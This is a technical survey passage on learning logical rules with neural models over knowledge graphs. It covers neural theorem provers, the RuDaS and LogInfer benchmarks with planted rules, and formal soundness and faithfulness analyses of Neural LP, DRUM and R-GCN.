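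Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, started from backward chaining, which works from the query towards the facts. To prove grandparent(Ada, Dan), it looks for a rule whose head matches the query, and then tries to prove each condition in the body. Ordinary backward chaining gives up as soon as two names differ. A neural theorem prover instead gives every relation and entity a vector and measures how similar two vectors are:

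similarity(s, t) = exp(−distance between the vectors of s and t)

Identical names have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. A query about "grandpa" can therefore match a rule about "grandfather" if training has placed the two relations' vectors close together. Variables match anything without lowering the proof's score.

The user supplies rule shapes such as r₁(X, Y) ← r₂(X, Z) ∧ r₃(Z, Y). The symbols r₁, r₂ and r₃ have vectors of their own, which mean nothing at first and acquire a meaning when training moves them close to real relations. Take the query grandparent(Ada, Dan), and suppose the similarities are as follows:

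| Part of the proof | Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and head of the rule | grandparent with r₁ | 0.9 |
| First condition and parent(Ada, Ben) | r₂ with parent | 0.8 |
| Second condition and parent(Ben, Dan) | r₃ with parent | 0.7 |

The people match exactly, so the score of this proof is the minimum similarity, 0.7. But any fact can match any condition to some degree, so another proof can use sister(Clara, Ben) for the first condition. If the similarity is 0.3 between r₂ and sister and 0.4 between Ada and Clara, that proof scores 0.3. The prover can also skip the rule and compare the query directly with a fact, such as parent(Ada, Ben). If the similarity is 0.5 between grandparent and parent and 0.6 between Dan and Ben, this proof scores 0.5. The score of the query is the maximum over all proofs, 0.7.

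Only the match between r₃ and parent affects this result, because a small change to the 0.9 or the 0.8 leaves the minimum at 0.7, and a small change to any other proof leaves the maximum where it was. If the query is a true training fact, gradient descent therefore only moves r₃ and parent closer together. For false facts, which are generated by swapping in random entities, it pushes apart the vectors in the weakest match of the best proof. While training on a known fact, the prover hides that fact, since it would otherwise match itself perfectly and the prover would learn nothing.

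The proof through the rule also works for new people such as Gita, Hal and Ines, because each name matches itself with similarity 1 whatever its vector. The direct proof depends on the similarity between the vectors for Dan and Ben, which training established only for those two people.

The number of proofs is a practical problem. Rocktäschel and Riedel point out that with 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible proofs, of which one receives a gradient. They kept only the best matches for the first condition. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, kept only the proofs with the highest scores. Both methods reduce computation, but the proofs they drop can no longer contribute to learning.

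Neural theorem provers also have a fixed maximum proof depth, which Rocktäschel and Riedel set to two. To avoid endless loops, they did not allow a proof to use the same rule twice, so a recursive rule for the ancestor relation could not extend its own conclusions.

Rocktäschel and Riedel's neural theorem prover had mixed results on real data. In one test it had to predict the regions of 20 countries, which one transitivity rule about location can solve. Over ten runs its AUC-PR averaged 90.8 ± 15.4 out of 100, against 99.4 ± 0.4 for ComplEx, which uses only embeddings. On the Kinship data, the prover's MRR was 0.60, against 0.81 for ComplEx. Training the prover jointly with ComplEx, with shared vectors, raised its MRR to 0.80. Rocktäschel and Riedel suspected that updating only the best proof slowed learning when the vectors started at random.

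### Correct predictions without the rule

de Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, tested this by planting rules in artificial data. In one setting there were 60 entities and five relations, each of which held for a random quarter of all pairs. They then chose three relations and made h(X, Y) true wherever both p(X, Y) and q(X, Y) were true. The prover started with three blank rules of exactly the right shape and only had to fill in the relations.

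They measured recall, the share of planted rules that the prover recovered, over 50 runs. They also measured how well it ranked true facts that followed from the planted rule above false ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a true fact scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows recall after a change to the training procedure that encouraged exploration:

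| Planted rule | Recall | AUC on facts | Recall with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, on one entity | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One condition, on a pair | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Two conditions, on one entity | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two conditions, on a pair | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Three conditions, on one entity | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

When the rule had two conditions on a pair, p and q, the original prover almost never found it, yet its AUC was 0.89. The prover could reach about that figure by learning only that h resembles p. Every fact that follows from the rule satisfies p, but only about one in five false facts does, so this shortcut alone would give an AUC of about 0.8 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.9. It would also wrongly predict h wherever p holds without q, but a test that mostly compares true facts with random false ones barely penalises this.

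de Jong and Sha trace the problem to competition between proofs. In the grandparent example, suppose r₃ starts further from parent, with a similarity of 0.4. The proof through the rule then scores 0.4, and the direct match with parent(Ada, Ben) wins with 0.5. Training moves grandparent closer to parent, which makes the direct match stronger still, and the rule receives no update from this fact. The prover can end up treating grandparents as parents.

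Their experiments support this account. At the end of training, the planted rule's score and the direct match's score had a correlation of −0.85. Results also varied greatly with the random initialisation. Halving the distance between the planted rule and the closest blank rule before training raised recall on rules with two conditions about one entity from 0.00 to 0.90. Increasing the number of blank rules from 3 to 50 raised it only to 0.06, and many more of the resulting rules were wrong.

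To remedy this, de Jong and Sha updated more proofs. They grouped proofs by the kinds of steps they use, which separated direct matches from proofs through a rule, and updated the two best proofs in each group. A rule that starts badly can then still improve. Neither change was enough on its own for rules with two conditions on a pair, where recall was only 0.16 when updating the two best proofs overall and 0.04 when updating the best proof in each group. For rules with three conditions, updating the three best proofs per group raised recall from 0.38 to 0.64.

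This is strong evidence that a prover can predict accurately without having learned the rule, and weaker evidence that exploration solves the problem. The planted rules had no intermediate variable, so unlike the grandparent rule, none required the prover to chain facts together. Most tests used a single planted rule. With two planted rules, the improved prover's recall on rules with two conditions about one entity fell from 0.92 to 0.47.

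### Conditional theorem provers: generating rules for each goal

Neural theorem provers try every rule on every goal. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed list of rules with a learned function that generates a few rules for each goal. In the simplest version, the function computes a vector separately for the rule's head and for each of its conditions, by multiplying the vector of the goal's relation by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector.

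Given the goal grandparent(Ada, Dan), a well-trained function would return a head close to grandparent and two conditions close to parent. The prover must then prove parent(Ada, Z) and parent(Z, Dan), either by matching them with facts or by passing them back to the same function, which proposes sub-goals for parent. As before, the prover matches vectors, takes the minimum along each proof and takes the maximum over proofs.

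In a second version, the function chooses a weighted mixture of the graph's existing relations, which keeps the conditions close to real relations. A third version stores a set of rules in memory and uses the goal to choose among them. Its rules are easier to inspect than those of the other versions, which exist only as outputs of the function.

The conditional prover saves computation mainly by trying fewer rules. On Nations, a small dataset of relations between countries, it generated two rules per goal, whereas the earlier prover tried sixty. If every rule has two conditions and each condition needs another rule to prove it, sixty rules give 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 combinations, while two rules give eight.

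Deeper proofs still take much more computation. With two rules per goal, there are eight combinations for two layers of rules, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. A chain of ten facts needs at least four layers if each rule has two conditions. *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN* (2022) describes both kinds of prover as searching until they find supporting facts or reach a preset depth. The prover also still has to compare sub-goals with the facts. The user still has to fix the positions of the variables in each rule, and with the form that Minervini and colleagues used (X to Z and Z to Y), the prover learns only chain rules.

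Generating rules also made training easier. All three versions reached nearly perfect training accuracy on kinship puzzles within 300 iterations. A greedy prover, which picks the stored rules that best match each goal, did not reach that accuracy even after careful tuning. Minervini and colleagues suggest that a hard choice among rules blocks the gradient, and de Jong and Sha gave a similar explanation for the original prover. The conditional prover also did better than most neural networks on kinship chains longer than those in training.

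On ordinary link prediction, the conditional prover's benefit is mainly that it needs less computation. Its MRR was 0.764 on Kinship, 0.709 on Nations and 0.852 on UMLS, while the reported scores for the 2017 prover, trained jointly with ComplEx, were 0.80, 0.74 and 0.93. Minervini and colleagues printed some of the rules they extracted, including sensible ones, such as that a child's child is a grandchild. They did not measure what share of the correct rules the prover recovered, so these experiments do not show whether it avoids the shortcuts that de Jong and Sha found.

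## Experiments with planted rules: RuDaS and inferential benchmarks

Real knowledge graphs do not come with a list of the rules that hold in them, so tests on them can usually check only a system's predictions. In an experiment with planted rules, the researcher chooses the rules first and generates facts from them. The system sees only the facts, and the researcher can compare what it learned with the original rules. De Jong and Sha used this design to show that a neural theorem prover can predict facts well without having found the rule behind them, but their rules were very simple and they planted at most two at a time. The later benchmarks RuDaS and LogInfer use larger and more varied sets of rules.

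### How RuDaS generates data

Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, presented a program that generates artificial datasets and scores the rules a system learns from them. They argued that a rule's fit to a real graph is a poor guide to its quality. For example, the rule that a company's CEO is male might fit most of the facts in a graph and still be wrong about many CEOs missing from it.

The relations in RuDaS have no meaning, only names such as p₁ and p₂, and the program builds each rule largely at random. The user controls the number and length of the rules and how they depend on each other:

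- Chain: each rule supplies facts to at most one other rule, as the grandparent rule does for the great-grandparent rule. The rules themselves need not be chain rules.
- Rooted graph: a rule can use the conclusions of several other rules.
- Disjunctive rooted graph: several rules can also lead to the same conclusion, like the two rules for uncle.

To create the facts, the program replaces the variables in the rules with constants, adds the facts that the rule bodies need, and derives the consequences. It then removes some of the consequences and supporting facts and adds irrelevant facts. Cornelio and Thost published 196 datasets with 20–40% of the consequences and 15–30% of the supporting facts missing, and with 10–30% irrelevant facts. The datasets are small, with roughly 50 to 1,100 facts and two to twelve rules, and no rule has more than two conditions.

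### Distance from the true rules

To score a system, RuDaS generates a new set of facts without noise and applies the planted rules and the learned rules to it separately. The H-score is the number of conclusions that follow from both sets of rules, divided by the number that follow from at least one of them.

In the six-person family, the planted grandparent rule gives two conclusions, grandparent(Ada, Dan) and grandparent(Ben, Eva). Suppose a system has learned this rule and also the false rule grandparent(X, Y) ← sister(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y), which adds grandparent(Clara, Dan). The planted and learned rules share two of the three conclusions, so the H-score is 0.67. Ordinary accuracy would be much less informative, because a system that has learned nothing gets 34 of the 36 possible grandparent facts right, for an accuracy of 94% and an H-score of 0.

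A second measure, the R-score, compares the rules directly. It matches each planted rule with the closest learned rule and counts the differences. If the planted rule is uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y) and the closest learned rule has father instead of parent, one of the three parts is wrong, so the R-score is 0.67. Additional false rules don't affect the R-score, but the H-score falls with every false conclusion they produce.

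### Results on RuDaS

Cornelio and Thost tested Neural LP, a neural theorem prover and two systems that do not use gradient descent, FOIL and AMIE+. FOIL is a logic-programming system from 1990 that treats missing facts as false. AMIE+ searches knowledge graphs for frequent patterns and allows for missing facts. The table gives averages over 120 datasets. Precision is the share of a system's conclusions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct conclusions that it reaches.

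| System | H-score | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| AMIE+ | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Neural LP | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

AMIE+ had the best H-score and the worst accuracy. The two neural systems had the lowest H-scores. Cornelio and Thost write that the neural systems' rules produce most of the correct facts along with many false ones, but the systems' recall of 0.24 and 0.39 does not support "most".

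Cornelio and Thost also describe both neural systems as robust to noise and missing facts. Neural LP's H-score was 0.063 on complete data and 0.065 on incomplete, noisy data, and the prover's scores were 0.048 and 0.057. Neither system's score fell, but both were already near zero on complete data. FOIL's score fell from 0.41 to 0.08. On a small dataset about even numbers, with a single rule to learn, the prover scored a perfect 1.0, so success on a problem of that size is weak evidence of success on larger sets of rules.

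Scores also varied with the structure of the rules. On chain datasets, AMIE+ scored 0.34, Neural LP 0.13 and the prover 0.12. On disjunctive rooted graphs, they scored 0.13, 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. Structure alone may not explain the difference, because the chain datasets happened to contain more rules of the kind AMIE+ can learn.

Neural LP can learn only chain rules, and many of the random rules had other forms, so its low scores partly reflect the limits of what it can express. This does not explain the neural theorem prover's failure, because Cornelio and Thost gave it all the necessary rule templates. Its failure is closer to the one de Jong and Sha found, where the prover had the right template but did not fill it in correctly. The averages may also overstate the performance of slow systems, since Cornelio and Thost set a 24-hour limit and did not penalise runs that exceeded it.

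### Good predictions without learning the rule

RuDaS can score only systems that produce rules. Embedding models such as TransE don't produce rules, so tests must rely on their predictions, which can be misleading even when the data contain a planted rule.

In *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021) generated a graph with 10,000 entities and 2,499 separate triangles. In each triangle, relation 1 led from A to B, relation 2 from B to C, and relation 3 from A to C, just as two parent facts imply a grandparent fact. They hid a random fifth of the facts. A model can infer a hidden fact only if the other two facts in its triangle are still in the training data, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The best possible MRR was therefore about 0.64, and TransE reached 0.62.

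Douglas and colleagues then trained a version of TransE whose relation vectors stayed at their random starting values. This version could not learn that relation 1 followed by relation 2 amounts to relation 3, yet its MRR was 0.58. They suggest that it may have relied on which entities were connected, regardless of the relation.

If TransE has learned the rule, the vectors for relations 1 and 2 should add up to the vector for relation 3. The sum differed from that vector by about 2% of the average length of a relation vector in the normal model, and by 145% in the frozen model. Adding random facts also widened the gap in MRR between the two models. With about three times as many random facts as planted ones, the normal model scored 0.48 and the frozen one 0.25.

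Replacing every relation with the same label in a graph of 2.5 million Wikidata entities lowered TransE's MRR only from 0.43 to 0.36. The drop was small partly because the negatives were easy, a problem that Ott and colleagues later examined in inductive tests. When half the negatives were drawn from entities that often occur with the relation, the MRR was 0.13 with the relation labels and 0.06 without them.

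### Why random splits do not test inference

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* that the standard benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model has learned rules. These benchmarks split a graph's facts at random into training and test sets, without checking whether the training set contains the evidence for each test fact. If grandparent(Ada, Dan) is in the test set and parent(Ada, Ben) is missing from the training set, a model that has learned the grandparent rule perfectly will still fail to predict the test fact. In the triangle experiment, about a third of the hidden facts could not be derived for this reason.

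Liu and colleagues set two requirements for what they call an inferential benchmark:

- The training set must contain examples of both the conditions and the conclusions of each rule. For every true test fact, it must also contain the facts from which the rule derives it.
- The negative examples, in training and in testing, must include false facts that a model would accept if it had learned a wrong rule, especially one that is too general.

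Their example of an over-general rule concerns mothers. In the notation used here, the correct rule is:

mother(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y) ∧ birth-giver(X, Y)

Suppose a model instead learns mother(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y), which wrongly classifies every father as a mother. Kate and Ben are Dan's parents, and the true test fact is mother(Kate, Dan). The usual way to make a negative example is to replace Kate with a random entity. In a graph of 10,000 people, this produces mother(Ben, Dan) only about once in 10,000 negatives. The model correctly rejects the others, because they do not name a parent of Dan. With one such negative for each true fact, its accuracy is above 99.99%. If the negative always names the father, the model accepts every true fact and every false one, so its accuracy is 50%. The correct rule gets 100% in both tests.

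### Building the LogInfer benchmarks

Liu and colleagues built their benchmarks, called LogInfer, by adding the consequences of planted rules to existing graphs. They used the graphs behind FB15k-237 and WN18RR, as well as LUBM, an artificial graph about universities. For the first two, they chose seven rule patterns and filled them with relations from the graph:

| Pattern | Form of the rule |
|---|---|
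| Symmetry | R(Y, X) ← R(X, Y) |
| Inversion | S(Y, X) ← R(X, Y) |
| Hierarchy | S(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) |
| Composition | T(X, Y) ← R(X, Z) ∧ S(Z, Y) |
| Intersection | T(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) ∧ S(X, Y) |
| Triangle | P(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) ∧ S(X, Z) ∧ T(Y, Z) |
| Diamond | Q(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) ∧ S(X, Z) ∧ T(Y, W) ∧ P(Z, W) |

In the triangle and diamond patterns, different variables must stand for different entities. The mother rule is an intersection, and the grandparent rule is a composition.

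Liu and colleagues kept the rules that applied most often in each graph, usually 200 per pattern on the Freebase graph and 5 or 20 on the WordNet graph. They deliberately allowed rules that make no sense, such as one that places people inside the languages they speak, because the aim was to test whether a system can learn a given form of rule. They applied each rule once, took a sample of the new facts, and divided it 8:1:1 between training, validation and testing. The whole original graph went into the training set, so it contained the conditions behind every test fact.

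They made negative examples in three ways, always as many as there were positive ones:

- Relevance-based sampling combines a relation from the head of a planted rule with random entities that took part in applying the rules.
- Position-aware corruption takes a conclusion and replaces one entity with another that already occurs in the same position of that relation. If the graph records Ada as Ben's mother, this method can turn mother(Kate, Dan) into mother(Ada, Dan).
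- Query-guided sampling deletes one or more conditions from a planted rule, applies the shortened rule, and uses the false conclusions as negatives. Deleting birth-giver from the mother rule gives mother(Ben, Dan).

Only query-guided sampling directly targets the over-general rule. Position-aware corruption would never produce mother(Ben, Dan), because the graph does not record Ben as anybody's mother. However, query-guided sampling needs a rule with at least two conditions, so Liu and colleagues used position-aware corruption for rules with fewer.

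*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) later extended LogInfer with rules that require a fact to be absent and with a "cup" pattern, P(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) ∧ S(Y, Z) ∧ T(W, X). The last two conditions need not lie on any path between X and Y, so applying the rule can require facts outside those paths. The extended datasets remain in use, for instance in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025).

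### Results by pattern

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems. Five were the embedding models TransE, RotatE, ComplEx, DistMult and BoxE. The sixth was R-GCN, a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each entity from its neighbours' vectors. The other two, AnyBURL and RuleN, are rule miners, which search the graph for rules that often hold. The table gives the AUC in percent for six of the systems on the Freebase graph, where guessing would give 50. The negative examples come from query-guided sampling for the last three patterns and from position-aware corruption for the others.

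| Pattern | TransE | RotatE | BoxE | R-GCN | AnyBURL | RuleN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 47.0 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Inversion | 90.1 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 84.3 | 93.9 | 86.0 |
| Hierarchy | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 85.3 |
| Composition | 86.9 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 73.6 | 91.7 | 86.5 |
| Intersection | 87.1 | 89.3 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 80.2 |
| Triangle | 91.7 | 93.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
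| Diamond | 77.9 | 83.4 | 77.5 | 86.6 | 67.8 | 69.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rule miners do better than the other systems on simple patterns but not on complex ones. This conclusion fits AnyBURL better than RuleN. On inversion and hierarchy, AnyBURL had a slightly lower AUC than BoxE but ranked entities much better, with an MRR of 0.56 against 0.33 on hierarchy. RuleN had a lower AUC than TransE on both patterns. But AnyBURL also had the best AUC on composition, which Liu and colleagues count as complex.

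Both rule miners did badly on the diamond pattern. AnyBURL accepted 99.9% of the true facts, but only 58% of the facts it accepted were true, which is not much better than accepting everything. Liu and colleagues note that the miners choose rules by how often they apply and do not use the negative training examples, so a rule is not penalised for leaving out a condition.

R-GCN was the best system on diamonds, with an AUC of 86.6 on the Freebase graph and 94.5 on the WordNet graph. But these scores do not show that it follows the planted rules, since Morris and colleagues found that there is no Datalog rule that R-GCNs trained on LogInfer data obey on every possible graph.

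Some models also did well on patterns they cannot represent exactly. RotatE cannot represent a one-way hierarchy, such as "every father is a parent", yet it reached 91.9 on this pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may treat the two relations as the same, and so also infer "father" from "parent". The benchmark would largely miss this mistake because its negative examples use the relation in the rule's head, here "parent".

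TransE cannot represent symmetry either, unless it gives the relation a shift of zero. On the Freebase graph it did worse than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 56.2, below the 66.7 of a baseline that accepted every test fact. But on the WordNet graph, its AUC on symmetry was 98.8. A model's scores therefore cannot be reliably predicted from what it can represent in theory, even when the researcher knows the rules.

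### The effect of harder negatives

Liu and colleagues also tested the systems on symmetry and intersection with random replacements as negatives, the method that standard benchmarks use. These are the AUC scores in percent, averaged over the eight systems:

| Negatives | Symmetry | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 90.9 | 96.0 |
| Relevance-based | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| Position-aware | 85.5 | 89.3 |
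| Query-guided | not applicable | 85.6 |

All eight systems scored lower with the hardest available negatives than with random ones. On intersection, TransE dropped from 98.9 to 87.1 and BoxE from 97.5 to 85.3. The planted rules were the same in both cases, so the high scores on standard benchmarks are partly due to easy negatives.

### Recovering a rule and implying it

AnyBURL and RuleN print their rules, which allowed Liu and colleagues to check them against the planted ones. They counted how many planted rules appeared in the output in the same form, and how many followed logically from the output. These are the percentages on the Freebase graph:

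| Pattern | AnyBURL, same form | AnyBURL, implied | RuleN, same form | RuleN, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 96.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Inversion | 96.5 | 98.5 | 70.5 | 93.5 |
| Hierarchy | 95.5 | 99.0 | 69.5 | 99.0 |
| Composition | 34.0 | 95.0 | 23.0 | 92.0 |
| Intersection | 0 | 90.5 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Triangle | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 94.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 89.5 | 0 | 73.5 |

AnyBURL and RuleN cannot produce intersection, triangle or diamond rules, but their output implies most of them. This can happen because a rule that is too general implies the correct one. For example, "every parent is a mother" implies "every parent who gave birth is a mother". Liu and colleagues checked this for the triangle pattern by deleting conditions from the planted rules. AnyBURL's output implied 99.5% of the shortened rules and RuleN's implied 89.5%, so the high percentages for implied rules are partly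 a sign of over-generalisation.

AnyBURL had the best AUC on the composition pattern but recovered only 34% of the composition rules in their planted form, even though it can express them. Liu and colleagues could not measure what share of the learned rules was correct, because the original graph already contains regularities that the miners also learn. RuDaS avoids this problem by generating the whole dataset.

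### Limits of planted rules

Planted rules usually hold without exception, but most regularities in real graphs do not. Douglas and colleagues give the example of inferring the languages people speak from the official language of the place where they work, which is a good guess but not a certain one. LogInfer's planted rules have no exceptions. RuDaS adds and removes facts at random, whereas real errors and exceptions often follow a pattern.

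de Jong and Sha did test weaker rules. In one experiment, the relation in the rule's head normally held for half the entities, and satisfying the rule's two conditions raised the probability to a chosen level. With their improved training procedure, the prover recovered 92% of the planted rules when the conditions guaranteed the conclusion, 82% when they made it 80% likely, and 34% when they made it 70% likely. The amount of evidence mattered as well. For rules that always held, recall was 0.16 when the data contained 11 facts that the rule could explain and 0.90 when there were 43. LogInfer uses the rules that apply most often, so it says little about rare ones.

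These benchmarks also do not test whether a trained neural model can handle new entities. Every entity in the LogInfer test sets also occurs in training, which is why TransE can be evaluated on them. RuDaS tests on newly generated facts, but it applies the extracted rules to them with a separate program instead of running the neural model. Liu and colleagues tested eight systems, but not Neural LP or DRUM.

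## Formal analysis of which rules a trained model obeys

Experiments with planted rules check a model's predictions on a limited set of test facts. Because a trained model is a fixed mathematical function, researchers can also analyse its weights and prove which rules it obeys on untested graphs. A group based mainly at the University of Oxford has done this for Neural LP, DRUM and several graph neural networks. They found that the standard versions offer few guarantees and designed modified versions that offer more.

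### Soundness and completeness

A rule is sound for a model if, on any graph, the model predicts every conclusion of the rule. A set of rules is complete for a model if, on any graph, the rules derive every fact the model predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are called faithful, and they always give the same output as the model. Because the models produce scores, a fact counts as predicted if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

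Suppose a model predicts grandparent(Ada, Dan) and grandparent(Ben, Eva) in the six-person family. The grandparent rule may then be sound for the model, but it is not sound if, in even one other family, real or imaginary, it derives a grandparent that the model does not predict. If the model also predicts grandparent(Clara, Dan), a set containing only the grandparent rule is not complete.

Soundness is the strongest claim of generalisation that a rule allows, because it covers any graph without new relations, including graphs with new people, many more people, unusual family structures and very different frequencies. Morris and colleagues prove that if a rule is sound and the user feeds the model's output back in as input, several rounds of the model yield at least as much as the same number of rounds of the rule. A model with a sound recursive rule for ancestor could therefore trace ancestors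 over any number of generations, provided each round keeps the known facts.

Testing can disprove a rule's soundness with a single graph but cannot prove it, however many graphs are tested. Soundness depends only on the model, so a sound rule can still be false. For example, if a model has wrongly learned that every parent is a mother, that rule is sound for it.

### Neural LP's rules and its predictions

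Neural LP scores a fact by adding up the weights of all the paths that support it, and it prints a list of rules with confidences. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, examined whether the list matches the predictions. Their main example translates easily to a family. Suppose a trained model predicts a fact only if its score is above 0.75, and has learned this rule with a confidence of 0.5:

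sister(X, Y) ← daughter(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y)

If the graph records only one parent, Ada, it contains daughter(Clara, Ada) and parent(Ada, Ben). One path links Ben to Clara, so sister(Clara, Ben) scores 0.5 and the model does not predict it. If the graph also records the other parent, Leo, it gains daughter(Clara, Leo) and parent(Leo, Ben). This second path raises the score to 1, and the model predicts that Clara is Ben's sister.

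No list of Datalog rules can reproduce this behaviour. A list that includes the rule derives sister(Clara, Ben) from one parent, when the model does not predict it, so the list is unsound. A list that omits the rule misses the prediction from two parents, so it is incomplete. A longer rule that asks for both paths does not help:

sister(X, Y) ← daughter(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y) ∧ daughter(X, W) ∧ parent(W, Y)

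In Datalog, different variables can stand for the same person. Z and W can both be Ada, so the longer rule applies whenever the shorter one does. Tena Cucala and colleagues used this argument to prove that some Neural LP models have no faithful Datalog program.

The user can still guarantee soundness by keeping only rules whose confidence exceeds the model's threshold. One match of such a rule is enough for a prediction, and other paths can only add to the score. Yang and colleagues rescaled the confidences they printed, so these cannot be compared with the threshold.

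Sound lists of this kind leave out most of what the model predicts. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP with a maximum rule length of three on 12 inductive benchmarks that Teru and colleagues built from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, a graph of facts collected automatically from the web. The rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted on the FB15k-237 and NELL-995 graphs, and typically 5% to 30% on the WN18RR graphs. The confidence of a rule with three conditions is a product of seven weights, which is about 0.008 if each weight is 0.5. Few rules can therefore pass a threshold of 0.01 alone, but the model can still predict a fact when many weak paths together pass it.

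The remedy is to replace every sum in Neural LP with a maximum. A fact's score is then the highest confidence among the rules that support it, so two parents give the same score of 0.5 as one. If rules and facts have the same threshold, the printed list of rules is faithful to the model. The change raised the AUC-PR on eight of the twelve graphs and lowered it on the four WN18RR graphs, where both versions stayed below 15%.

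A faithful list can still contain false rules. In the larger family from the discussion of Neural LP, parent, aunt, brother and husband each have a weight of one half. The new version gives Jon, Finn and Ben 0.25 each, so Dan's father ties with his two uncles. The advantage is that the list now certainly includes the two false rules that cause the error, as long as the threshold is below 0.25.

### DRUM: the cost of counting

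DRUM adds up several matrix products. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* that it counts paths too. In their example, a model predicts flu only for people who have had contact with at least two flu patients.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem by extending the rule language with a condition that two variables must stand for different people. With Z ≠ W added, the longer sister rule matches the model's behaviour. They proved that every DRUM model has a faithful set of rules in this extended language, and they gave an algorithm that finds it. However, the algorithm has to go through every combination of paths that might together reach the threshold. For a graph with three relations (six with their inverses) and a maximum length of two, there are 6 possible bodies with one condition and 36 with two. A body with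 one condition either matches or does not. If two matches are always enough for a prediction, the algorithm must distinguish three cases for a body with two conditions, which are zero, one or at least two matches. This gives 2⁶ × 3³⁶ combinations for each target relation, or about 10¹⁹.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed options that need less computation. One leaves DRUM unchanged and extracts rules for a single chosen graph. These rules are sound on every graph and derive all the model's predictions on the chosen one. Extracting them took less than three minutes on every benchmark.

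The other option is to simplify the model. SMDRUM uses maxima within each product, so it cannot count paths, but it still adds the products together. Its rules can therefore combine several paths, for example to conclude that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there. MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the products, which limits each rule to a single chain and makes faithful extraction easy. This table shows F1 scores in percent, with each of the first three rows averaging four inductive graphs:

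| Data | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM | Neural LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| NELL-995 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
| WN18RR | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 93.8 |

The simpler models lose little performance on FB15k-237 and none on the family data. On NELL-995, nearly all of MMDRUM's drop in score comes from one graph, where it scored 31.9 and DRUM scored 85.4. On WN18RR, the drop appears on all four graphs. For comparison, the ordinary list of rules from an unmodified DRUM model covered less than 7% of the model's predictions.

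One of the top rules in MMDRUM's faithful list for the family data is wrong: brother(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ brother(Z, Y). If Ben and Jon are brothers, the rule implies that Ben is his own brother, and because the list is faithful, the model must predict this too.

Some newer rule learners lack such guarantees. Johnson and colleagues tried several informal ways of extracting rules from GLIDR's weights and found that none worked best for all rules. One rule they extracted for niece mixed the conditions for having an uncle with those for having an aunt.

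### R-GCN: predictions that extra facts can erase

R-GCN does not produce rules, so Morris and colleagues worked directly from its weights. Each layer of the network computes a new vector for every node v of the graph:

vₗ = σ(bₗ + Aₗ · vₗ₋₁ + Σₖ Bₗ[k] · Σᵤ uₗ₋₁)

Here l is the layer number, k runs over the relations, and u runs over the neighbours that relation k links to v. A, B and b contain the trained weights. The function σ never returns a negative number, and in the hidden layer it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each vector entry is called a channel. An input channel is 1 if the node has the corresponding property and 0 otherwise. The network predicts a property if that property's output channel reaches the threshold. To predict relations, Morris and colleagues added nodes for pairs of people, so "grandparent" becomes a property of the pair (Ada, Dan).

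The weights in A and B can be negative, so a new fact can lower a score. Datalog conclusions, in contrast, never disappear when the graph gains a fact. Morris and colleagues therefore classified output channels by how they respond to extra facts:

- Safe: all the weights that contribute to the channel, in every layer, are zero or positive, so extra facts cannot lower its value.
- Increasing: extra facts cannot lower the value, although some weights may be negative. For example, two negative weights in successive layers can cancel out.
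- Unbounded: by adding the right facts, one can always push the value below the threshold.

They also defined stable channels, which extra facts do not affect at all. Every safe channel is either increasing or stable.

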